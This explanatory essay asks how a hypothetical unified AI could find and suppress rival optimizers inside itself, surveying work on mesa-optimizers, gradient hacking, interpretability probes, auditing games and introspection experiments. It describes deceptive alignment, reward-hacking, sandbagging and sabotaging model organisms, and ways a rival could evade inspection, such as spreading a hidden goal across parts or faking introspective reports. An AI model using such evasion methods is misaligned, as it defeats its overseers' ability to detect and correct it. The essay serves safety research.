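# How a Unified AI Could Police Itself Against Rival Optimizers Arising Inside It

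## What is a rival optimizer inside an AI, and how could one arise?

A unified AI is a hypothetical AI that makes the top-level decisions in its world and has no outside rival. It could be a single system or a tightly coordinated set of copies. It would be one kind of singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level (*What is a Singleton?*, 2005). A world republic or a world dictatorship could be another. No unified AI exists, so claims about how it would work internally rest on theory, reliability engineering, biology or experiments with present AI models, and these sources differ a good deal in strength.

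A singleton has no competitors, but it may still have internal conflicts. Bostrom lists the ability to prevent threats, "internal or external", among the powers that define one. A singleton could contain many agents with goals of their own, and a machine singleton might run evolutionary algorithms inside itself to increase its diversity. Bostrom thinks that a singleton could last forever, provided that its surveillance and other security technology stop internal challenges from emerging. When a state goes bad, its neighbours may overtake it, invade it or serve as a model for reform. A unified AI has no neighbours, so if one of its parts took over the rest, nobody outside could put it right.

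### Why parts of one agent might disagree

Any capable agent consists of parts, and those parts can work against each other. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a theoretical survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the task of preventing this "subsystem alignment". The problem arises partly because agents need to split up hard problems. An agent that builds houses may assign the stairs to a subprocess, meaning any part of its computation, such as a trained component, a search procedure or a running copy. If the subprocess has only the stairs as its goal, it may make the rest of the house worse to improve them. Giving it the entire goal of building the house would avoid this, but then the agent would have a second house-builder inside it and the problem would still not be split up. So the agent gives the subprocess a simplified substitute for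 the goal, and the subprocess may learn to convince the wider system that the stairs are finished without finishing them.

Search increases the risk of a rival optimizer arising. An agent that does not know how to solve a problem can search a large space of candidate solutions and keep whatever scores well. If the space is rich enough, some candidates are themselves programs that search and plan, and the agent may adopt one without knowing it.

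Around 2016, writers on AI safety called such an accidental product an optimization daemon. *Optimization daemons*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, uses the term for an optimizer that "crystallizes" inside another system under heavy optimization pressure. The standard example is natural selection, which optimized DNA for replication so hard that DNA came to specify human brains, which are themselves optimizers. The goals of those brains at first correlated well with reproductive success, but the correlation weakened after people began to create and share ideas and their abilities grew very quickly. The entry's AI example is a hypothetical system that heavily optimizes one of its internal parts until a daemon takes over the whole system and maximizes something that used to correlate with the amount of available memory.

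*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but is not an optimizer, because it doesn't search for anything. The training process is the base optimizer. A trained model that runs such a search itself is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective is the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues hoped to replace the earlier term "daemon", which they found misleading and too human in its associations.

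Programmers choose the training objective, but the mesa-objective emerges from training, which keeps whatever produced good results on the training data. In the paper's example, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to reach doors or to reach red things, and the training results look the same either way. The difference would show only in a maze with doors of another color. Hubinger and colleagues call a model pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the intended one only on past training data. Deceptive alignment is the extreme form, in which a capable model behaves as if it shared the training objective but does not. They also draw an analogy to evolution, which selects for reproduction yet produced people who choose to have no children, though they warn that the analogy would not survive intense scrutiny.

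"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines a mesa-optimizer as the whole trained network and explicitly rejects the picture of a small agent inside it. A unified AI, however, would presumably train many networks and use them as components, so each would be a subprocess of a larger system. An internal rival is a subprocess that optimizes for a goal in conflict with the whole system's goal. A mesa-optimizer would be a rival only if its objective conflicted in this way, and a running copy with bad instructions could be a rival without any accident in training. Self-policing means that the unified AI detects and suppresses internal rivals itself, without outside overseers. The inspector is the part of the system that examines other parts.

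### Random errors, blind patterns and planners

An inspector would also find problems other than rivals in this strict sense, and defences that work against one kind of problem can be useless against another.

A random error, such as a flipped bit or a corrupted file, isn't aimed at any goal. The damage it does will not adapt to the repair, and a second, independent check will usually catch what the first one missed.

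A self-reinforcing pattern is a structure that persists or spreads because of its effects on the process around it, without any foresight. Selfish genes and cancers are biological examples, and an early AI program called EURISKO produced a rule that listed itself as the creator of other useful rules. Such a pattern can get past a particular check because the variants that the check misses survive, but it cannot adapt to a check before encountering it.

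A rival that plans can take inspection into account, because it models the system around it and chooses actions for their expected results. Demski and Garrabrant describe a mesa-optimizer that becomes aware of the process selecting it. It then scores well only to survive selection, while looking for signs that training has ended and it can stop pretending. Bostrom calls this change in behavior the treacherous turn.

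Good behaviour is poor evidence against a treacherous turn, as Demski and Garrabrant show with a simplified case. Suppose that a safe program prints 1 forever, that a single 0 is a catastrophe, and that nobody can understand the code. Let BB(L) be the largest number of 1s that any program of length L prints before printing a 0. To be certain from observation alone that a random program of length L is safe, an observer has to watch it print BB(L) ones. BB(L) is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. Averaging over programs doesn't solve the problem, because even if every other program of that length were an easy case, the average would be about BB(L)/exp(L), which also grows faster than any computable function. Limiting how much computation the program may use fails as well, because slightly longer code can lengthen the delay again.

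This worst-case argument assumes an observer who cannot look inside, while a real inspector could. But Demski and Garrabrant also warn that an agent with intelligent parts should not rely on outsmarting them unless it has a strong explanation of why it always can, and this warning applies to inspection too.

### Demons in imperfect search

It is less obvious how a pattern with no foresight could come to steer a powerful process. John Wentworth's *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020) offers an explanation through a fable about a ball rolling down a surface with very many dimensions. The ball stands for gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their parameters in the direction that most reduces the loss, a measure of error. Gradient descent uses only the local slope, so a steep drop behind a small bump has no effect on it. Random noise would normally carry the ball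 over the bump eventually, but this never happens if the bump grows taller as the ball rolls alongside it.

Suppose two bumps push the ball in different directions. The ball follows one, which keeps shaping its path, and leaves the other behind. Over a long descent, the ball tends to end up next to the bumps that control it best, which are the tall ones that steer it away from competing bumps. Its progress slows greatly, even though much lower ground lies all around. Wentworth calls these structures demons.

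In the general pattern, an optimizing process has a flaw in how it searches, something exploits that flaw, and a feedback loop strengthens the exploitation. Wentworth finds this pattern in the origin of metabolism. Chemical systems drift towards states of lower free energy, but energy barriers can block this. Some early molecules happened to raise or lower those barriers in ways that produced more copies of themselves, and life grew out of that loop. The pattern also appears in companies. Managers take actions that look good instead of actions that make money, and some of those actions, such as changing how the company evaluates its managers, widen the gap between looking good and making money.

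Readers asked Wentworth how a demon differs from an ordinary local minimum, a dead end that every optimizer runs into. Wentworth replied that the difference depends on whether a selection process goes on among the bumps, not on the shape of the hill. On a surface of pure noise, a bump that steers the ball now has no tendency to steer it later, so Wentworth would not expect demons there, but could not state in numbers what a surface needs in order to produce them. Another reader objected that a feedback loop is not an optimizer. That seems right, and it is a good reason to distinguish blind patterns from rivals that plan. Another commenter noted that a search running purely inside a computer can always return to a saved state or restart at random, so a demon can waste its time but cannot trap it forever, whereas an agent acting in the world can lose real resources to one.

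*Tessellating Hills* (2020), by the pseudonymous programmer DaemonicSigil, implements the fable in code. The state of the model is a list of seventeen numbers, x0 to x16, all starting at zero. The main term of the loss is minus x0, so gradient descent mostly drives x0 upward. The programmer then added sixteen small, hilly functions called splotches, each made of a few random sine waves and tied to one of the side dimensions x1 to x16. A splotch gains weight as the state moves along its own dimension. Up close, the landscape looks like the same hills repeated, and the mixture of splotches changes only over long distances. If the splotch tied to x5, for example, happens to have a ridge that deflects the state towards higher x5, that splotch gains weight and deflects the state more strongly.

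The published charts show a single run, with a constant step size and a little noise. For about 2,500 steps, x0 climbed steadily while the sixteen side dimensions wandered roughly at random. Then a combination of splotches that reinforced one another grew rapidly, driven by the large gradient. Its growth slowed after step 3,500 and stopped at about step 4,000. The search then stayed in a local valley and made no further progress.

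It is doubtful that this demonstrates much. When a reader remarked that the strengthening effect was built in, DaemonicSigil, the programmer, agreed that the model was "pretty contrived" and shed little light on how common demons are. One reader got the same stall with a single side dimension, where there are no rival splotches for selection to choose between. DaemonicSigil tried other random seeds, found one that produced no demon, and took some comfort from it. A commenter replied that the ridges in that run happened to lie exactly at right angles to x0, a coincidence that probably becomes exponentially rarer as dimensions are added, and that even this run slowed sharply after about 15,000 steps. The commenter's simpler explanation was that the search gets stuck on the first slanting ridge it meets. A later rerun with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 steps also seemed to be heading for a minimum,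 although the person who ran it was unsure of the settings. *Tessellating Hills* shows that gradient descent can stall on a function designed to make it stall, but it is still unclear whether selection among patterns caused the stall.

### Would training produce a rival at all?

A planning rival needs a planner, and Hubinger and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect training to produce one. Let P be the optimization power that training applies, measured in bits, where one bit halves the space of remaining options. Let N be the number of different situations that each need their own policy. The trained model can itself apply x bits of optimization in whatever situation it meets, and a model able to do that costs training f(x) bits to find. The rest of the training effort goes into tuning and has to spread over all N situations. If training maximizes the total power available in each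 situation, it picks

x* = argmax over x of [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ].

In a toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, each extra bit of search by the trained model gains a full bit in every situation, while the tuning given up for it is divided by N, the number of situations. Internal search is therefore more useful in more varied environments, and few environments are as varied as a whole world under one manager. The toy model accounts for the computation needed to run the search only by limiting x, the amount of search.

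*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) starts from the computation that search uses each time it runs. Human programmers like short code, and the shortest code for a problem is often a plain search through the options. Neural networks are instead limited by a fixed amount of computation. The post's example is a network with 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-add operations per step and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Within such limits, every candidate the network evaluates uses up resources that a set of direct rules could have used to find a better answer. The post acknowledges exceptions such as randomized mazes, which have no regularities that would allow shortcuts. It also acknowledges that a network could pursue a goal without searching, as a thermostat pursues a temperature.

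Wentworth objected that capable problem-solvers rarely enumerate options, and that relying on subproblems, abstractions and general rules of thumb, as they do, is also search. The two sides mostly disagree about what "search" means. An inspector has reason to use the broader meaning, because looking only for explicit enumeration would miss a subprocess that reliably steered towards a bad outcome by other means.

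Gradient hacking is when a rival inside an AI protects itself from the training that produced it. *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), from the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that a subnetwork has almost no way to do this. Suppose a subnetwork H makes another part of the network, X, give wrong answers. Wrong answers raise the loss, so gradient descent simultaneously damages H's internal machinery, disrupts its inputs, weakens its connection to X, makes X less sensitive to it, and reduces X's influence on the final output. H cannot prevent this by producing lower losses later, because each update takes no account of past or future losses. A tripwire that raises the loss when H is altered would not protect it either. Gradient descent computes only the immediate slope, so it would set off the tripwire and then remove the harmful effects through further training.

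The argument comes from theory and from its author's failed attempts to build a gradient hacker by hand. Conjecture acknowledges gaps in practice, since engineers cap very large updates, average updates over batches, and sometimes build in parts that gradients cannot reach, and gradient descent is slow in some badly shaped regions of the landscape. Most of these gaps would be visible without a detailed understanding of the network, but a rival that made its effects cancel out across a batch would be much harder to spot. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* reaches a similar conclusion from experiments in which developers deliberately train a model to resist later fine-tuning. Fairly brief fine-tuning undoes their work, even though they have full control over the process and more means than a hidden optimizer has.

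Both arguments concern supervised training on data that the model does not choose. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the results of its own actions, so its outputs affect what it trains on next. Conjecture counts this as another way a rival could arise. Genetic algorithms offer even less protection, since they accept any change that helps and so leave room for rivals to survive. A unified AI would surely learn from its own actions, and Bostrom imagines one that also runs evolutionary algorithms, so the two reassuring arguments apply least to the kinds of training where it most needs protection from rivals.

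Holly Elmore speculates in *Genes did misalignment first* (2025) that a mesa-optimizer might rediscover gradient hacking by reasoning, which requires a planner, or that a circuit might happen to resist rewriting without one.

Selecting for efficiency may not exclude rivals in advance. *Open question* (2018), by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, asks whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a daemon. Christiano suspects that it cannot, because a daemon that predicts well for ulterior reasons has to use part of its circuit to decide whether to predict well, and a smaller circuit could leave that step out. This is hard to prove, because the daemon's computation may be entangled with the useful work or even cryptographically obfuscated, and then no efficient procedure can turn the circuit into a smaller one without the daemon. Obfuscation would defeat an inspector for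 the same reason. Hubinger later argued, according to the discussion under *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, that if search is the most efficient way to do some task, then one can construct a task whose minimal circuit is deceptive.

### Learned planning in real networks

Hubinger and colleagues wrote in 2019 that mesa-optimization would mainly concern systems more advanced than those of the time. Direct experimental evidence of learned planning has existed since 2025. The most detailed evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

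Bush, Chung and colleagues, in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), studied an agent whose designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a search routine. They counted its behaviour as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by their predicted consequences, and acted on them. For each square of the board, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the network's activations (the values it computes as it runs) and predict the direction in which the agent would next push a box off that square. The probes did far better than similar probes that were given only the raw board. Together, their predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In one level, the network first formed an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one because the first was blocked. When Bush and colleagues altered the network's representations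 of such routes, the agent's behaviour changed to match.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues analysed a similar network down to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They identified 59 of the 96 channels in its hidden state as storing the plan. Erasing the memory of those channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, against 10.5 percent for the other 37. The network extends paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and prune it, and the strongest remaining path suppresses its competitors. The researchers conclude that mesa-optimizers that act in an environment exist. They also found that the network's learned values differ from its reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 for every step, but the learned values do not track path length. The difference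 is harmless because the network still favours short paths, though only because these tend to connect first.

The evidence is thinner in language models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), Hanna and Ameisen tested small open models from the Qwen-3 family on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", a model must already represent "accountant". Only the 14-billion-parameter model did this consistently. Hanna and Ameisen found features in it that represented the coming word, and switching those features off lowered its performance on the "an" cases. Even the larger models they studied seldom planned far ahead in rhyming couplets.

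None of this shows a rival inside a larger mind. The Sokoban planner is the entire network, so it has no larger system to oppose, and it does more or less what its training rewarded. But the experiments do show that ordinary training can produce a planner that nobody programmed. They also suggest how hard it could be to inspect an AI for one. Taufeeque and colleagues had full access to a small network that plays one game, and a good guess about what to look for, but they still could not interpret 21 of its 96 channels.

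### Prevention and policing

The surest defence would be to prevent rivals from forming. Arbital sets out four conditions and asks that at least one of them hold wherever an AI applies optimization pressure to anything:

1. The pressure is knowably and reliably too weak to create daemons.
2. The thing under optimization is too limited to contain a daemon, however strong the pressure.
3. The AI understands optimization and daemons well enough to avoid creating other mechanisms that reason.
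4. The AI creates only subagents that share all of its goals and safety properties, down to answering to the same shutdown button.

When Arbital published the list, the first condition, weak pressure, seemed to protect every existing system, though nobody could be certain. It would be hard to maintain in an AI that runs a world. The example for the second condition is a three-layer network that is not recurrent, meaning it does not feed its state back into itself, but the Sokoban planners are recurrent. The third condition has a known weakness, since a rule that excludes one type of daemon may simply shift the outcome to the nearest type that the rule misses. The fourth requires the unified AI to have already solved subsystem alignment.

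Self-policing is for the places where none of the four conditions holds, or where the system cannot tell whether one does. It has five main tools:

- Self-interpretability is the system's ability to work out from its own weights and activations what its parts compute and aim at.
- Restoring a checkpoint, a stored copy of the system's full state, takes the system back to a time before the rival arose.
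- Retraining adjusts the weights of a suspect part until its unwanted behaviour stops.
- Limits on self-modification keep the inspector and its rules in a protected core, a small body of code that no other part of the system can alter.
- Redundant copies work on the same question and vote, which overrules a lone faulty copy but gives no protection against a common-cause failure, a fault that strikes several supposedly independent copies or checks at once because they share an origin.

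## Could the system find a rival by reading its own internals?

A unified AI could read every number inside itself. Its weights are stored, and it could record the activations of any part while it runs. It could also copy the part, run the copy on the same input, change one value and see how the output changes. Neuroscientists cannot do this with a brain. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) points out that an experimenter can alter a person's mental state only through what the person sees or hears, while a researcher with a model's weights can set its internal state directly and know exactly what changed.

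A unified AI could read the numbers inside it without understanding them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow. A unified AI would have to close this gap for its own parts. Almost all the evidence on whether it could comes from experiments in which people or other models inspect current language models.

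### Probes, features and circuits

The simplest instrument is a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. A total above some threshold counts as a sign that a certain property is present. Probes take so little computation that an inspector could apply thousands of them to everything the system computes. They can also be very accurate. Ferrara altered the internals of open models and trained probes to tell the altered runs from untouched ones. On new examples, the probes were right 95.8 percent of the time in one model and 75 percent in another, compared with 50 percent for guessing. At the last layer before the model answered, the probes made no errors.

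A probe has to learn from labelled examples, and the inspector would have no confirmed examples of a natural rival. It could build some rivals on purpose and train the probe on those, but natural rivals might look different. A probe that predicts its labels well can also mislead. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments whose labels came from a model's internal states, and found that a probe could predict many of those labels from the input alone. Similarly, a probe for scheming might only detect that the system is processing a text about scheming. Even when the system does contain the information a probe is looking for, the probe doesn't show that any part of the system uses it.

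Feature methods need no labelled rivals. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a tool called a sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few of them:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … , with almost every f equal to zero.

A person or a model then labels each direction, or feature, by looking at the inputs that activate it. By mid-2024 researchers could do this for models with billions of parameters. An inspector might find a feature for avoiding inspection without having looked for it, but the inspector would have many features to look through. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used a dictionary with about 131,000 features for every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model. Barez and colleagues list several known faults of such dictionaries, including features that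 never activate, duplicates, and features that change when training starts from a different random seed. A rival's goal could also lie in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to rebuild.

Circuit tracing looks for causal links inside a model. Its basic operation is activation patching, which Li and colleagues illustrate with the prompts "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". The researcher copies an activation from the Rome run into the Paris run and checks whether the answer changes. Many such swaps produce a map of which parts influence which. This map would be the best evidence against a suspected rival, because it could show, for instance, that a part behaves well only when it represents the inspector as watching.

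However, the inspector can trace a behaviour only with an input that produces it. A rival that waits for a rare event is always present in the weights, but it may have no effect on the activations the inspector records on ordinary days. An important component can also look unimportant when researchers disable it, because other components can take over its work, which Ferrara cites as the "Hydra effect".

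### Models that read other models' activations

A newer approach trains a language model to describe activations in words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a copy of the target model to accept the target's activations as part of its prompt, along with a question in ordinary English. The training set had about a million examples, including questions about the target's instructions and exercises in predicting nearby text. For an 8-billion-parameter model, training this copy took only ten hours on one high-end chip.

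Karvonen and colleagues also tested their oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. Some of these models gave hints about a word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of reading internals. On models that followed hidden coded instructions, the oracle scored 59 percent and the best earlier method 52 percent. The oracles had not been trained on activations from any retrained model. This is encouraging because an inspector would often have to read parts of the system that had changed since it learned to read them.

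An oracle answers only the questions it gets, and its training needs activations whose meaning somebody already knows. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed both requirements. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation h into a text z. Another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that text alone. Training reduces the average of

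‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstruction. If the reconstruction is good, the text must carry much of the information in h. After training, the texts let the reconstructor account for 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

*Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the AI company Anthropic's account of the same work, describes a test of whether its model Claude would take destructive actions while writing code. The texts showed signs that Claude suspected a test 16 percent of the time, although it never said so. The figure was 26 percent on a standard coding benchmark and below 1 percent in real conversations. A rival planning a treacherous turn would need to tell tests from real life, and the tool seems to have detected Claude making that judgement.

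The texts can get details wrong. One quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually keep to the right theme, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring positions in the text. That makes the texts useful for choosing where to look next, but a weak basis for the system to delete part of itself. Omissions are a bigger worry when the target is a rival, because the training score averages over the whole activation and leaving out a small component barely affects it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the score compares each text with only one activation, so training does not push explanations to rule out alternatives. A text might therefore fit a loyal part and its imitator equally well. Each description also takes hundreds of tokens (words or pieces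 of words), which Anthropic considers too much computation for large-scale monitoring during training.

A unified AI with an archive of earlier copies could narrow the search by reading only what has changed. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the activations of an original model from those of a copy trained to conceal a word. Descriptions of the difference revealed the word for most of the models they tested. Even without subtraction, a verbalizer, which describes activations in words, can partly read an altered copy when it was built for the original. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), such a verbalizer produced the secret word at 14 to 27 percent of positions. It gave different answers for three copies that processed identical text, so it was not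 just rephrasing the input. Subtraction cannot reveal a rival that was already in the earlier copy.

### Audits of models with hidden goals

Auditing games are closer to the real problem than tests in which the inspector knows there is a secret word to find. One group trains a hidden goal or habit into a model, and others investigate without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward model, the automatic scorer used in training, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams discovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Sparse autoencoders were among the techniques that helped. In another 2025 game, the models deliberately underperformed on tests, and investigators could not identify them from their inputs and outputs alone.

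AI agents soon began to play the same game. The agent in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, could talk to the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden goal in 13 percent of attempts and tended to get stuck on its first ideas. When many agents worked in parallel and an outer process combined their findings, the rate rose to 42 percent. These figures may be too high, because Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent.

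Those wins required both interpretability tools and a search of the training data, and the tools helped mostly by leading the agents to the data that caused the problem. A rival that arises naturally may not come from any identifiable data, so Anthropic repeated the game in 2026 without giving the auditor the training data. The target had dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, and the auditor had to name the one motive behind them all. It succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3 percent of the time with other interpretability tools.

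The broadest test so far gives weaker support for reading internals. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of one model with 14 hidden behaviours, including secret political loyalties and flattery, and also trained them not to confess. The investigator, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses per run and succeeded if at least one was correct. With ordinary conversation alone, it succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool raised this to 58 percent without reading internals, by using a second model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. On models whose hidden behaviour came from reading documents and whose training against confession was mild, tools that read or altered internals raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average. With stronger training against confession, the same tools lowered success by three or four points.

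Some of the difficulty came from the investigating agents rather than their tools. One target cheated on programming problems by writing answers that fitted only the test cases. Its sparse-autoencoder features pointed to the formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating. With another target, the features helped by suggesting that it had views on AI regulation, and success rose from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of such evidence. That seems likely, but a unified AI would also have more capable parts to inspect.

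Success also depended heavily on how the hidden behaviour was trained in. Averaged over all tools, the success rate ranged from 51.3 percent for the easiest type of training to 22.2 percent for the hardest. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) found similarly large differences for activation oracles, even when the hidden behaviour was equally strong in every version. An inspector that tests its own skill by planting practice rivals could therefore get very different scores depending on how it plants them. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that narrow retraining leaves clearer traces than a goal that emerges diffusely, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that gains on implanted behaviours may not carry over to natural ones.

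Auditors do much better against open disloyalty. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic but did not train them to hide. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three and did not accuse either of two harmless models.

### Asking the system about itself

The unified AI could instead ask its parts what they are doing, which would take fewer resources. An inspector measures weights and activations with an instrument that the suspect part does not operate. The suspect part produces an introspective report itself, so the report's accuracy depends on how closely the part's answer matches its internal state. People often give sincere but false explanations of their own behaviour, and language models have learned from human writing how introspection is supposed to sound.

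*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments from 2025 that tested whether such reports ever reflect real internal states by injecting concepts into Claude models. To get a pattern that stood for a concept, Lindsey recorded a model's activations on the request "Tell me about" followed by a word, and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added the pattern to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. An answer counted only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word, so that it couldn't read the concept off its own output.

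Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best. Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. The standard models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. In one failed trial with "ocean" injected, the model answered that it detected no injected thought, then said that the ocean remained calm. Random patterns, which stand for no known concept, had to be much stronger before the model detected them, and even then it detected only 9 in 100.

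Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests a way to attack introspection. The researchers forced the model to output an unrelated word, "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to. Normally it answered that the word was an accident. But when they had also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it answered that it had meant to write the word. A rival able to write to the system's activations might therefore get the system to mistake the rival's actions for its own.

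Researchers have since traced part of the mechanism behind these reports. In the open model Gemma3-27B, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found "gate" features that produce the answer no by default, and earlier features that switch the gates off in response to unusual disturbances. Training models to refuse requests also appears to suppress honest detection. Removing the internal direction responsible for refusals raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent, though false alarms rose from zero to 7.3 percent. In a later study, *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), the same model correctly reported and named 33 percent of the concepts set aside for testing. When the researchers asked only for the first word that came to mind, the same injections produced the concept about 3 percent of the time, so a general tendency to say the injected word does not explain the correct reports.

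Singh and colleagues doubt that this amounts to self-monitoring. They added trials in which the prompt alone pushed a model towards a concept, with nothing injected. Four open models often still reported an injection, even when instructed to tell the two cases apart. The models may detect that something is odd without being able to identify whether it came from an internal change or the prompt. Even a vague warning would help a system police itself, but a patient rival that had always been there might not seem odd.

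Ferrara's results are the most discouraging. In more than 78,000 measurements on eight open models, Ferrara either altered an internal component or only pretended to, then asked the model whether anything had changed. The probability that a model's report ranked an altered run above an untouched one was about 0.5007, where guessing gives 0.5. The probes described earlier easily found the alterations in the same activations, so the information was present but did not reach the answer. One model stated noticeably lower confidence after an alteration, but its yes-or-no answer never changed.

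These findings are hard to fully reconcile. Ferrara's models had at most 15 billion parameters, fewer than Gemma3-27B, but *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) found that three models of similar size to Ferrara's could identify the position of an injected concept better than chance. That study tuned the injections to each model and kept the concepts that worked best, whereas an internal rival would not be tuned or selected to be easy to detect. There is also some evidence that models have self-knowledge without injections. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers helped others predict its behaviour more than a different model's explanations did.

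Training can improve the reports. One model trained to report this type of alteration detected it almost perfectly on Ferrara's test, and *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trains models to disclose hidden objectives when asked. But if the rival writes the answer, or can influence it, better introspection gives it more knowledge it can use to lie. Lindsey also mentions that introspection could support more advanced deception. A unified AI would be safer treating reports as leads and checking them against its instruments.

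### Can an inspector understand a system that contains it?

The inspector is part of the unified AI, which limits what it can know. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an agent inside its environment is smaller than the environment and cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. The same applies to an inspector inside a larger mind. Suppose it takes N bits to describe the system's complete state and the inspector has n bits of memory, with n smaller than N. The system has 2^N possible states and the inspector only 2^n, so each inspector state must represent an average of 2^(N−n) system states, which the inspector cannot tell apart. If N = 1,000 and n = 100, that average is 2^900. A complete model would also have to include the inspector, its model, the model inside that model, and so on.

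The argument applies only to the system's complete state at one moment, not to its code, since a program can contain its own source code. Where the state has regular patterns, the inspector can also compress its description. Most importantly, the inspector doesn't need to hold everything at once, because it can read one part from storage, record what it finds and move on to the next. It can also freeze a copy of a part and study it with more computing power than the part itself uses, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do when they use most of two models to describe a single layer of one.

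The inspector cannot examine every part of the system at once while the system keeps running. By the time it finishes the last part, the first will have changed, and a rival that can move between parts could have entered one that had already passed inspection. Inspecting a frozen copy of the whole system solves this, but the copy shows only how the system was when it was copied, so it leaves out the inspector's own current state.

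### Dividing the work among copies

The obvious answer is to have many copies of the inspector each study a small part of the system. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an analysis of whether institutions run by AI could keep their values for millions of years, proposes something similar. Fresh copies with less context would supervise the AI systems doing long tasks, test them often and read their thoughts with transparency tools.

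No experiment discussed here divides one mind among inspectors in this way. The nearest evidence is the rise in success rate from 13 to 42 percent when Anthropic pooled the findings of many agents, but each agent studied the whole model, and pooling mainly corrected for bad first guesses. Even that gain looks modest, because four attempts would have been enough to reach it if the agents had failed independently and the outer process had always recognised a correct answer (1 − 0.87⁴ is about 0.43). Anthropic ran many more, so either the agents tended to miss the same things or good findings were lost when the results were combined. A unified AI made of copies should expect both problems.

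Division works well for a rival that fits inside one part, but it may fail completely if the rival's goal is spread across several. Suppose three parts each hold one random bit, and the system acts on a hidden goal whenever an odd number of the bits are 1. An inspector that reads any two of the bits can't predict better than chance whether the system will act. The same scheme works with any number of parts. Ordinary training probably wouldn't produce such a neat scheme, but a planner could build one deliberately.

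Goals could also be spread out without any plan. Forethought points out that people seem to store their values as a combination of heuristics, intuitions and habits of thought, and AI systems may do the same. One part might slightly overrate the benefits of more hardware, another might underrate the risks of secrecy, and a third might schedule audits a little late. An inspector examining any one part would see only a small, forgivable bias. Current models already spread out much simpler abilities. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the researchers took concepts that Gemma3-27B usually detected and replaced the direction in activation space that best separated them from undetected ones. Detection fell from 66.1 to 39 percent. When they kept that direction and replaced everything else, detection fell to 44.4 percent, so neither piece held the ability by itself.

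Checking combinations of parts quickly becomes impractical. A system with 1,000 parts has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Inspectors could instead report to a coordinator that looks for patterns, but their summaries would leave out details. Even with the relevant evidence in front of it, a single agent failed to notice the cheating programmer in AuditBench. Tracing an action back to all its causes avoids checking combinations, but it requires an action to start from, and with a treacherous turn the first revealing action may come too late.

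### Who inspects the inspector?

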